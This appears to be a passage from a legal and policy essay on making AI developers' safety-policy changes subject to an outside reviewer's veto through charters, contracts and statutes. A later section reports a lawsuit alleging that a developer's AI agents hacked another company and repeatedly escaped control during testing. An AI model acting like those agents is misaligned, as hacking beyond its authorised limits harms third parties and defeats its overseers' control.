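A change reviewer could use the same distinction. Changes that weaken the policy would take effect only with its approval, while clarifications and improvements would take effect unless it objected. The reviewer could then concentrate on the weakening changes while still seeing the rest.

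California law made this easier, because it lets a non-profit's founding documents require a named outsider's consent to amendments. The Empowered Community is a legal entity and can go to court to enforce its rights. It can also challenge decisions through ICANN's Independent Review Process, and it can remove individual directors or, if four of its members agree, the whole board.

Dividing the veto among several holders makes it harder for the company to defeat it by winning over or pressuring one of them, but it also slows decisions. At ICANN, rejecting a standard bylaw amendment takes up to about ten weeks, including a petition, a public forum and a final vote. Anthropic revised its safety policy so frequently in 2026 that a process of that length would often still have been running when the next version arrived. AI developers also lack a ready-made community like ICANN's, whose members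 have a strong interest in how domain names work and were each organised before 2016.

The Empowered Community made its first decision on a fundamental bylaw in 2017, when it approved a minor transfer of work between board committees. This shows that the procedure works, but not how the members would behave if ICANN badly wanted a change they disliked.

### A model clause

The clause below combines these devices in a special share, here called Class R, that the reviewer holds. It is a plain-language sketch, and a real charter would need far more detail.

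1. The company will keep a safety policy and a public list of the documents on which its commitments depend. In this article, "the policy" means all of them.
2. A weakening of the policy has no effect until the holder of the Class R share consents in writing. Until then, the policy in force continues to bind the company.
3. Other changes may take effect at once. If the holder finds within 30 days that one is a weakening, the old wording counts as having stayed in force.
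4. The Class R share pays no dividends and has no other vote. The company may not redeem it. The holder may transfer it only to a body that is independent of every frontier developer.
5. Without the holder's consent, the company may not alter or avoid this article by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise. It may not transfer its frontier models to another company that has not adopted the same article.
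6. The holder may inspect the records it needs and may sue to enforce this article.

Item 5 does the most to prevent evasion. Without it, a developer could move its models to an affiliate that the veto doesn't cover. For Google DeepMind, the clause would also have to bind its parent, Alphabet.

Adopting the clause would take an ordinary charter amendment, which Anthropic's founders and board could probably pass without much help from other investors. After that, they could not remove it without the holder's consent. They would therefore want to decide beforehand how long the arrangement lasts and what happens if the holder stops functioning, because a share with no active holder could freeze the policy indefinitely.

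The weakest point is the second sentence of item 2, under which the policy in force "continues to bind the company". A safety policy is usually only a public statement of what the company intends to do, so after a refusal the developer could leave the text unchanged and stop following it. The reviewer could show that no valid revision had taken place, but it might have no right to make the company test a model or delay a release.

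The obvious fix, a duty to comply with the policy, would put a developer at risk of breaching its own charter whenever an evaluation was a few days late, and customers might ask whether contracts signed during a breach were valid. The developer would respond by promising less. A narrower duty could cover only a short list of central promises, with a court order to perform them as the sole remedy and no effect on customer contracts. The reviewer would still have to learn of a breach in time to ask for the order.

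## Giving the veto by contract

A published safety policy is usually not a contract, so a special share alone might not make a developer follow it. A contract generally requires an offer that someone accepts, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and consideration (something of value that each side gives the other). A developer that posts a policy on its website asks for nothing in return and keeps the right to change the text.

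Airline passengers faced this problem in *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation* (2004). Northwest had described on its website how it would limit the sharing of passengers' information, then gave passenger records to NASA for security research. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim. It reasoned that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read the policy.

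Employees have a better argument, because they give their work in return. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other jobs if theirs were eliminated, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, if it does not interfere with benefits employees have already earned. On that reasoning, people who joined an AI developer because of its safety policy might win some notice before the policy is weakened, but they could not prevent the change.

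A court can also enforce a promise without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. It may limit the remedy to what the reliance cost, though. An engineer who took a pay cut to join a careful company might recover some money, but the company would not have to restore its promise to pause. (Whether a broken public promise is also deceptive is a matter for consumer and securities law.)

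### What the developer would promise

To create a binding veto, the developer has to promise it to a particular party that gives something in return. If that party is the reviewer, its promise to examine each proposal within a set time should be enough, since courts rarely ask whether an exchange was equal.

The contract would attach the policy in force. The developer would promise that no weakening takes effect without the reviewer's consent, and that it will keep following a short list of central commitments in the attached text. The charter clause lacked this second promise. A contract also lets the parties choose a different remedy for each commitment. A late evaluation might lead to a modest fee, while deploying a model without its promised safeguards could justify a court order.

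The contract needs a fixed term, because courts often let either side end an open-ended agreement on reasonable notice. It should require the developer to impose the same terms on any company that acquires its frontier models. If the counterparty owns stock in the developer, the parties can also use section 122(18), Delaware's provision on stockholder contracts.

### Who would enforce the promise

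The reviewer is the most natural counterparty, since it exists to protect the policy. But a non-profit reviewer could run out of money in a dispute over the contract long before a large developer did. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

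Large customers can afford to sue, and they can also leave. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none provided more than 10 per cent. That averages 5 per cent each, or roughly $850 million a quarter at the third quarter's revenue. A right to leave if the developer weakens its safety policy without approval would therefore be a serious threat if the customer were willing to use it. But customers mostly want reliable service, low prices and early access to the best model, and a weaker policy may bring that model sooner. A customer might also drop its objection in return for a discount.

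Some customers have other motives too. Meta is among Anthropic's largest customers and has been trying to reduce its use of Anthropic's models as it builds up its own, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Meta might enforce the promise to slow a competitor, or use a minor breach to escape an unwanted contract.

Lenders have more practice at enforcing promises of this kind. In 2019 the Italian utility Enel began selling bonds whose interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if the company missed an environmental target. Enel missed an emissions target for 2023 and had to pay the higher rate on the bonds tied to that target. The increase takes effect without a lawsuit, but it is a weak deterrent for a frontier developer. On a $10 billion loan, a quarter of a point costs $25 million a year, about what Anthropic took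 in every three hours last quarter. A clause that lets the lender demand early repayment would be a stronger deterrent. However, lenders want their money back, so they often waive a breach for a fee when the borrower can still pay. A company that has just raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private placement can also refuse loans with inconvenient conditions.

An insurer has a direct interest in preventing harm it would have to pay for. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over harm caused by its models. But insurers cap their payments. With a cap of $1 billion, an insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it has little financial reason to care about the catastrophes that safety policies mainly address. Many business insurance policies also last only a year. If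 the insurer's main sanction is to deny a claim after an accident, victims may receive less compensation.

Rival developers have the strongest reason to object when one of them weakens its policy. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's listing documents as saying that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, which suggests that Anthropic would value an enforceable promise from its rivals. But the developers may all want to loosen their policies at once, in which case none would sue.

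| Counterparty | What it mainly wants | Would it enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | To preserve the policy's protections | Yes, if it has enough money and an adequate remedy |
| Large customer | Reliable service, low prices, early access | Mostly as a bargaining tool |
| Lender | Repayment | When a breach threatens repayment; otherwise it may sell a waiver |
| Insurer | Fewer claims it must pay | For ordinary losses, but less for catastrophes above its cap |
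| Rival developer | To stop competitors gaining an advantage | Readily, unless all of them want the same weakening |

The reviewer should therefore sign the main contract and have money set aside for litigation. Large customers could add termination rights to their own contracts, as long as the veto does not depend on them.

### Cancelling the promise behind the reviewer's back

If a customer signs the contract instead, and it merely names the reviewer as the body whose consent the developer needs, the reviewer is a third party. Under section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, the reviewer can then enforce the contract only if it is an "intended" beneficiary. To qualify, it must meet two requirements. First, recognising its right to performance must be appropriate to carry out the parties' intention. Second, either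 the performance must pay a debt that the customer owes the reviewer, or the circumstances must show that the customer meant to give the reviewer the benefit of the promise.

A power to refuse revisions is an unusual benefit, so the contract should expressly allow the reviewer to enforce it. Members of the public would almost certainly be incidental beneficiaries, who gain from a contract but cannot sue to enforce it.

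Even an intended beneficiary can lose its right, because section 311 allows the original parties to change or end the promise by a later agreement unless the contract says otherwise. They lose this power if the beneficiary, before hearing of the change, materially changes its position in justifiable reliance on the promise, sues to enforce it, or assents to it at the request of one of the parties.

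A developer could sign a contract with a customer in January that gives a reviewer a veto, propose weakening its safety policy in June, and offer the customer a discount in July for agreeing to delete the veto. If the reviewer had only waited, it might have no claim. If it had hired staff, it could argue that it had relied on the promise, but it would have to prove this in court while the developer was already following the new policy.

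The parties can close most of this gap by forbidding, in the contract, any change to the veto without the reviewer's written consent, and by asking the reviewer to assent on the day they sign. A customer could still end the veto by declining to renew the contract when its term ends. The developer could also usually raise against the reviewer any defence it had against the customer, such as unpaid bills. A reviewer that signs its own contract avoids both problems.

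### Court orders

Ordinary damages would do little for the reviewer. Courts award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. The reviewer loses almost no money when the developer weakens its policy without approval, so it could win the case and receive only a dollar.

The reviewer would usually want an injunction (an order forbidding the developer to act under the new text) or specific performance (an order to do what it promised). Courts grant these when money would not be an adequate remedy, and they are more willing to forbid a definite act than to supervise a complicated duty. In the English case *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), a judge would not force an opera singer to perform at one theatre but forbade her to sing at a competing one. A reviewer would likewise find it easier to enforce "do not deploy this model before the outside test is complete"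 than "maintain adequate security".

The reviewer would often need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, since a trial might take longer than a model's commercial life. To get one, it must usually show that it is likely to win and that it faces irreparable harm in the meantime. The developer could reply that the risk is speculative and that any harm would fall on people other than the reviewer. The parties can agree in advance that weakening the policy without approval causes irreparable harm. Delaware's courts often give such clauses considerable weight, but federal courts tend to give them less.

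Whoever wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a month's delay threatened a tenth of the revenue of a company Anthropic's size, a judge might ask for more than $500 million, which no non-profit reviewer is likely to have. The contract should therefore waive the security or cap it at a sum the reviewer can afford. That term may not bind a judge, but without it the reviewer might be unable to get an order even when its claim is sound.

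### Agreed payments and escrow

The parties could instead agree on a sum that the developer must pay for a breach. American courts enforce such a clause if the sum is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. They don't enforce a penalty, which is a sum so large that its purpose is to punish or frighten the other side. A sum large enough to protect a veto may count as a penalty, because it is meant to deter the developer and the reviewer's own loss from a breach is small.

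English law is more flexible. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although overstaying caused the operator no direct loss. The court did so because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the charge was not out of proportion to it. A reviewer could make a similar argument about preserving a safety policy, so the parties might choose English law for the contract.

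They could also describe the sum as a price, so that the developer may either get consent or pay. That avoids some of the trouble with penalties, but a developer willing to pay could then weaken the policy despite a veto.

Escrow makes the promised payment easier to collect. The developer would deposit a sum with a neutral agent, usually a bank, when it signed the contract. If the reviewer certified that the developer had acted on an unapproved weakening, the agent would pay the money to a charity named in advance, unless the developer challenged the certificate before a judge or arbitrator within a few days. The reviewer should not receive any of the money, because the reviewer would then profit from finding breaches. The developer would also have to replace the money after each payment, since otherwise there would be nothing to pay out for a second breach. The rule against penalties would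 still apply, so the developer could argue that the deposit was excessive.

How much a $500 million deposit deters a company depends on the company's size. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, according to Nolan. That is about $185 million a day over 92 days, so the deposit equals 2.7 days of revenue. The table shows the same calculation for earlier annual figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and for the annualised rate for late October that Prothom Alo reports.

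| Period | Revenue | Revenue per day | Days of revenue in $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | $1.05 million | 474 |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | $12.6 million | 40 |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $185 million | 2.7 |
| Annualised rate on 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | $222 million | 2.3 |

The 2025 figure is the latest for a full year, and US securities rules require an auditor to examine the annual accounts in a listing document. The two later figures are the company's own. A deposit larger than Anthropic's entire 2024 revenue was worth less than three days of its revenue by the autumn of 2026.

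If weakening the policy let the developer release a model a month early, and the model raised that month's revenue by just over 9 per cent, the developer would take in more than $500 million in extra revenue. Some of that would go on computing costs, so the increase would have to be larger for the extra profit to exceed $500 million. Still, a fixed sum is a poor choice for a company growing this fast. A deposit equal to 30 days of the latest quarter's revenue would have been about $5.5 billion, and the developer could top it up every quarter. But a court is more likely to call a larger deposit a penalty, which is a good reason to seek an injunction as well.

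### Consent in bond agreements

Companies that sell bonds have long had to get outside consent before changing their promises. A bond's terms are in an indenture, a contract between the company and a trustee, usually a bank, that acts for the bondholders. The company and the trustee can typically correct an error, or make a change that does not materially harm bondholders, without asking them. Most other changes need the consent of holders of a majority of the debt. Changes to the amount or date of payment generally need the consent of every affected holder. The Trust Indenture Act of 1939 protects the right to payment in this way for many publicly sold bonds.

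Some agreements, particularly for bonds backed by a pool of loans, also let the company make certain changes only if a rating agency confirms that it will not lower or withdraw its rating because of them. The agency applies something like the equivalence test, since the new terms must leave the bonds as creditworthy as the old ones.

These checks have failed in ways that matter for a safety reviewer. An American trustee usually has narrow duties until the company defaults. It may rely on a certificate from the company's officers and a lawyer's opinion that an amendment is allowed, and it can often refuse to act unless bondholders promise to cover its costs. After the 2008 financial crisis, investors complained that trustees had done nothing about defective mortgages. In *Commerce Bank v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2016), a New York appeals court held that a trustee had no duty to look for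 breaches. A reviewer on similar terms would mostly check that the developer's paperwork was complete.

Rating agencies have more expertise, but the company selling the bonds usually pays them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A confirmation also covers only the rating, and a change can hurt bondholders without altering it. Agencies sometimes decline to answer, so many agreements treat the condition as met if the agency waives its review or stays silent. If an AI developer's contract had such a term, a reviewer would approve by default any weakening of the safety policy that it lacked the staff to review.

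Companies can also buy consent. In the 1980s the struggling company Oak Industries offered to exchange its bonds for cash or other securities, but only for holders who agreed to remove protections from the old bonds. Holders who refused risked being left with bonds that no longer had those protections. The Delaware Court of Chancery declined to block the offer in *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986). If a veto over a developer's policy changes depended on the votes of many customers, the developer could similarly offer better prices only to those that agreed to weaken the policy.

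### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows how a contractual check on a parent company can fare. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and integrity, while Unilever took charge of finance and operations. The independent directors, called Class I directors, would choose their own successors. The arrangement seems to have lasted more than two decades before anyone sued over it.

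In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded the next year by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local businessman, Avi Zinger. Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, arguing that its founders had insisted on "explicit language" to protect the brand (Fortune, 2022). A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, and the parties settled in December 2022. The independent board may have had a good case, but the sale had already gone through.

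In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza and other political subjects. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. In December 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and kept a 19.9 per cent stake.

By late January 2026, six of the eight members of the Ben & Jerry's board had left, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost their seats through a nine-year term limit applied retroactively. The two remaining members had links to Magnum and Unilever. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026) reports that Ben & Jerry's said the board changes breached the merger agreement, while Magnum said the directors had become "ineligible" and it had acted within its rights.

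The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity funded by the brand, joined the lawsuit after saying that Magnum had stopped its funding. Magnum told Reuters that it remained committed to funding the foundation and that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (both accounts from Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

Unilever and Magnum asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the independent board had no right to bring many of its claims and that the parent company kept ultimate authority, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel largely agreed about who could sue and dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth, as DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) reports.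 He held that under the agreement's "plain meaning", neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors.

The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

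Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace the foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). In September, Cohen was still accusing Magnum of silencing the brand. The company replied that it had recently taken public positions on immigration enforcement and voting rights (Food Processing, *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*). No one seems to have appealed the ruling, and the surviving claims have not yet reached a final judgment.

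The August ruling settled who could sue over most of the dispute, but it did not decide whether Unilever and Magnum had kept their promises. The question of who could sue is the most useful part for a safety reviewer, because the independent board had authority over the social mission but no clear right to defend that authority in the company's name once the owner controlled the company. A reviewer should be a party to its contract and have an express right to sue in its own name over every promise in it, including those on appointments and funding.

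The eligibility rules matter just as much, because even a precisely worded veto would be of little use if the developer could introduce a term limit and remove the people who exercise it. A reviewer outside the company is safer than a special board within it, provided that the contract stops the developer from changing who qualifies. The reviewer's funding should be in its account or in escrow before any dispute begins. The text of a safety policy is also much less vague than "social mission" was, so a change reviewer might have fewer arguments about the limits of its authority, though it would still have some.

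### Agreements among rival developers

Developers could sign contracts with one another, each promising not to weaken its safety policy without a reviewer's consent. Such contracts could be challenged under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A good motive is not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety.

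The legal risk depends on what the developers agree with one another. If each signs a separate contract with a reviewer, for its own reasons and without consulting the others, there may be no agreement among competitors. Sharing a reviewer raises slightly more concern, because the reviewer could pass one developer's release plans to another. The joint scheme described earlier, in which the vetoes take effect only once four of the five largest developers have signed, is plainly an agreement among competitors. A court would probably weigh the scheme's benefits against its effects on competition, since the companies could still compete on price, quality and speed within their own policies.

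A reviewer's refusal could still delay a product. A court would be more likely to treat the scheme as a cartel the more it resembled a joint decision about when to release models or how many to offer. Developers should therefore have no vote on one another's revisions, and probably no right to sue over them. Denying them that right would remove the most motivated enforcer in the table above.

A shared policy can also hold safety back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. A joint veto should cover only minimum commitments, leaving each developer free to adopt stricter ones without telling the others.

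Developers can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would reassure them but would not stop private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Under a 2004 statute, standards bodies that register with the government face only actual damages for their standard-setting work. The companies taking part do not get the same protection, and only Congress could give the developers a firm exemption.

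## Giving the veto by statute

A contract binds only the developers that sign it. A legislature could impose a veto on every large developer, including those that would never agree to one, and no company's board could repeal it. No jurisdiction is known to have done this for AI safety policies, but several laws regulate what happens when a policy changes, and a legislature could build on them.

### What developers must already do

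California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), such a company must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

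Nobody has to approve the modification, and the public may learn of it late. A developer could change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The section does not specify which version the developer must follow in the meantime. The state could reasonably argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one.

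The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the statute does not define "material modification". The developer therefore makes the first judgement about whether a change requires a public justification. Anthropic called the changes in version 2.2 of its safety policy minor, although they excluded more insiders from the threats that a security standard covers. A company that likewise judged a change to its SB 53 framework minor might publish no reasons for it.

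SB 53 doesn't require anyone to find a developer's reasons persuasive, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that justified weakening its policy with invented test results could therefore break the law.

The attorney general enforces the civil penalty, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes. The maximum is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

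An early dispute showed that compliance can depend on how a framework is interpreted. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that were also capable of long-range autonomy. If the watchdog was right, OpenAI had narrowed a protection without revising the text. SB 53 gives outsiders no quick way to settle such a question, because only the attorney general can bring it before a court, by filing a lawsuit.

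SB 53 could still give legal force to a veto that a developer adopts voluntarily. A framework must describe how the developer revises it, and the developer must comply with the framework. If the framework said that no weakening takes effect without a named reviewer's consent, a developer that weakened it or deleted that provision without consent would breach state law. The reviewer could not collect the penalty, and the penalty is small, but a developer could adopt this arrangement without new legislation. Anthropic would have to put the provision in its SB 53 compliance framework, because a veto written only into its Responsible Scaling Policy might not have legal force under SB 53.

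New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely follows SB 53, including in its rules on publishing and modifying frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This office would be well placed to review changes to safety policies, but it currently has no known power to approve them.

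Anthropic also backed Illinois's SB 315, another transparency measure, according to The Decoder. It adds annual independent audits from 2028. If these audits check only compliance, a developer could amend its framework before a difficult audit. The auditor might notice and report the amendment but has no known power to refuse it.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a public authority gets more information about changes to safety policies. The act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations. Most of these companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory keeps a safety framework, assesses it at least once a year, and records how and why each version differs from the last.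 The signatory also gives the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming an update. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code.

The AI Office receives the update after the company has confirmed it, so the office is notified but does not approve the change. But the European Commission, of which the office is part, can respond to a bad revision in other ways. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore make OpenAI restore a deleted safeguard if the AI Act itself required something equivalent, but not merely because OpenAI had once promised it.

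### Deception law and California's suit against OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue companies that mislead their customers, even without an AI statute. The FTC came close to reviewing a policy revision in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information. It rented some anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this and applied the new policy to information it already held.

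The FTC treated the broken promise as deceptive and the retroactive change as unfair. Under the settlement, Gateway had to get customers' consent before applying a material change to information it had collected earlier. Each customer could therefore veto a change, but only for their own data, and Gateway could still set new terms for information it collected later. Safety policies mainly protect people who have never dealt with the developer, so a regulator would find it harder to identify who had been cheated by a change.

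On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI on a related theory over the July attack in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can use it to pursue breaches of other statutes, potentially including SB 53.

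Part of the case rests on OpenAI's own safety commitments. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He says this was misleading because the company did not follow its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards the company had produced since the attack.

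These are claims about whether OpenAI kept its word. If OpenAI had openly withdrawn a commitment before July, the state could hardly have claimed that the commitment misrepresented OpenAI's practice in July. Deception law may even encourage a developer to weaken a policy publicly before breaking it. The same limit applies to Florida's earlier lawsuit. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, and a company that disclosed the risks would be harder to sue on that ground.

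The public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public, and he wants a judge to order the company to change them and give up the profits. A court that agreed could require safeguards even if OpenAI's policy no longer contained them. But the court would have to judge, after an attack, whether the company's conduct was dangerous, which is much harder than comparing two versions of a document.

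The suit could also lead to a veto if the parties settled and asked the court to approve an order forbidding OpenAI to weaken certain safeguards without an outside monitor's consent. OpenAI would then have to persuade the monitor or ask the court to modify the order. California judges may modify an injunction when the facts or the law have materially changed, or when justice requires it, a standard that resembles the *Rufo* test. Neither side is known to have suggested such a term.

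The complaint also gives a reason to guarantee a reviewer access. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a state attorney general has trouble learning what happened after an attack, a private body relying on the developer's goodwill would probably do worse.

| Law | What happens when a safety policy changes | Can anyone refuse the change? |
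|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer publishes a material modification and a justification within 30 days | No; the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks the statute |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Much the same duty | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent auditors examine the developer each year from 2028 | No known power |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A signatory explains the change and sends the text to the AI Office within five business days | No, but the Commission can order safeguards or restrict a model |
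| Deception law | The developer must not mislead people about what it does | No, though a court could impose a veto as part of an order |

### Notified bodies in the European Union

Another part of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to a private veto, but it covers "high-risk" systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, rather than frontier models. Providers of some high-risk systems (the companies that put them on the market) must obtain a certificate from a notified body. A notified body is a private organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a national authority has designated to certify products or quality systems under EU law.

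Under Annex VII of the act, the provider submits its quality management system, a set of written policies on matters such as design, testing, risk management, and who is responsible for what. The notified body decides whether the system meets the act's requirements and gives its reasons. The provider must then keep following the approved system, and the notified body audits the provider periodically.

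If the provider intends to change the approved system, it must tell the notified body. The body decides whether the changed system would still meet the requirements or needs a new assessment, and must again give reasons. If the body doesn't approve the change, the provider can't adopt it and keep relying on the old approval. Without a valid certificate, the provider may not sell a system that needs one.

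A frontier developer's safety policy resembles a quality management system, since both describe how a company will control its own conduct. Annex VII therefore shows that a legislature can require a company to submit changes to such a document to a private body before making them, and that the body's decision can have legal consequences.

A statute modeled on Annex VII would have to make the reviewer compare the proposed policy with the one in force as well as with the statute. Under Annex VII, the notified body compares the new system with the statute rather than with the old system, so a provider that has exceeded the legal minimum may fall back to it. This might be tolerable where the minimum is demanding, but SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its "approach" to subjects such as thresholds and cybersecurity. If California copied the Annex VII test, a reviewer might have to accept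 even the removal of Anthropic's old pause commitment, because a framework without one can still describe an approach.

The AI Act also lets providers of systems that continue learning after release describe certain future changes in their original application. If the notified body accepts those changes, they do not require a new assessment. A frontier developer could likewise ask its reviewer to approve a conditional change in advance. For example, the policy could allow six months between evaluations instead of three once the developer had shown that the longer interval produced better tests. The reviewer would then only have to confirm that the developer had met the condition.

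The act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so Annex VII is largely untested, but EU rules on medical devices have used a similar procedure since the 1990s. That procedure's worst failure involved a change that the manufacturer hid. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had approval to make breast implants from medical-grade silicone, but used cheaper industrial silicone in many of them. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, inspected the company regularly without discovering this, and the French authorities found it in 2010.

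In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections or examine the devices themselves, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. New rules adopted that year require unannounced audits at least once every five years. A reviewer of AI safety policies would depend just as much on the developer's honesty about changes it did not write into the policy. Policies are easier to compare than implants, but a company can still keep the approved text on its website while following an internal memo that departs from it.

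### California's private verifiers and auditors

California has begun to create a similar profession but has not given it similar power. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, poor records or a cybersecurity lapse.

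A designated organisation may assess a company's AI system and the internal controls the company needs to comply with state law. It can reach an unfavourable conclusion, but it cannot halt a model or refuse a change to a framework. SB 813 does not require developers to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

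AB 1405, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as chapter 178 of that year's statutes, deals with auditors more widely. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry and sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Registration may help a developer choose a competent reviewer, but it gives the reviewer no authority over the developer.

The original version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went much further. It would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. Certification would have helped developers in injury lawsuits, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff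 proved otherwise.

That version would have given developers a reason to accept private regulation voluntarily, but legislators removed the certificates and the presumption. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that a later draft still covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition of a covered audit mentions only controls needed to comply with state law.

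One California statute now requires developers to maintain a safety framework, and another creates a procedure for recognising private experts. A short third statute could connect them by providing that a change that weakens a framework has no legal effect until a designated organisation approves it. SB 813 would not prevent this, because it provides only that its own chapter does not oblige anyone to use these organisations. The legislature would still have to specify the test for approval and overcome whatever opposition led it to drop the stronger version in 2026.

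### Who could block under Amodei's proposals

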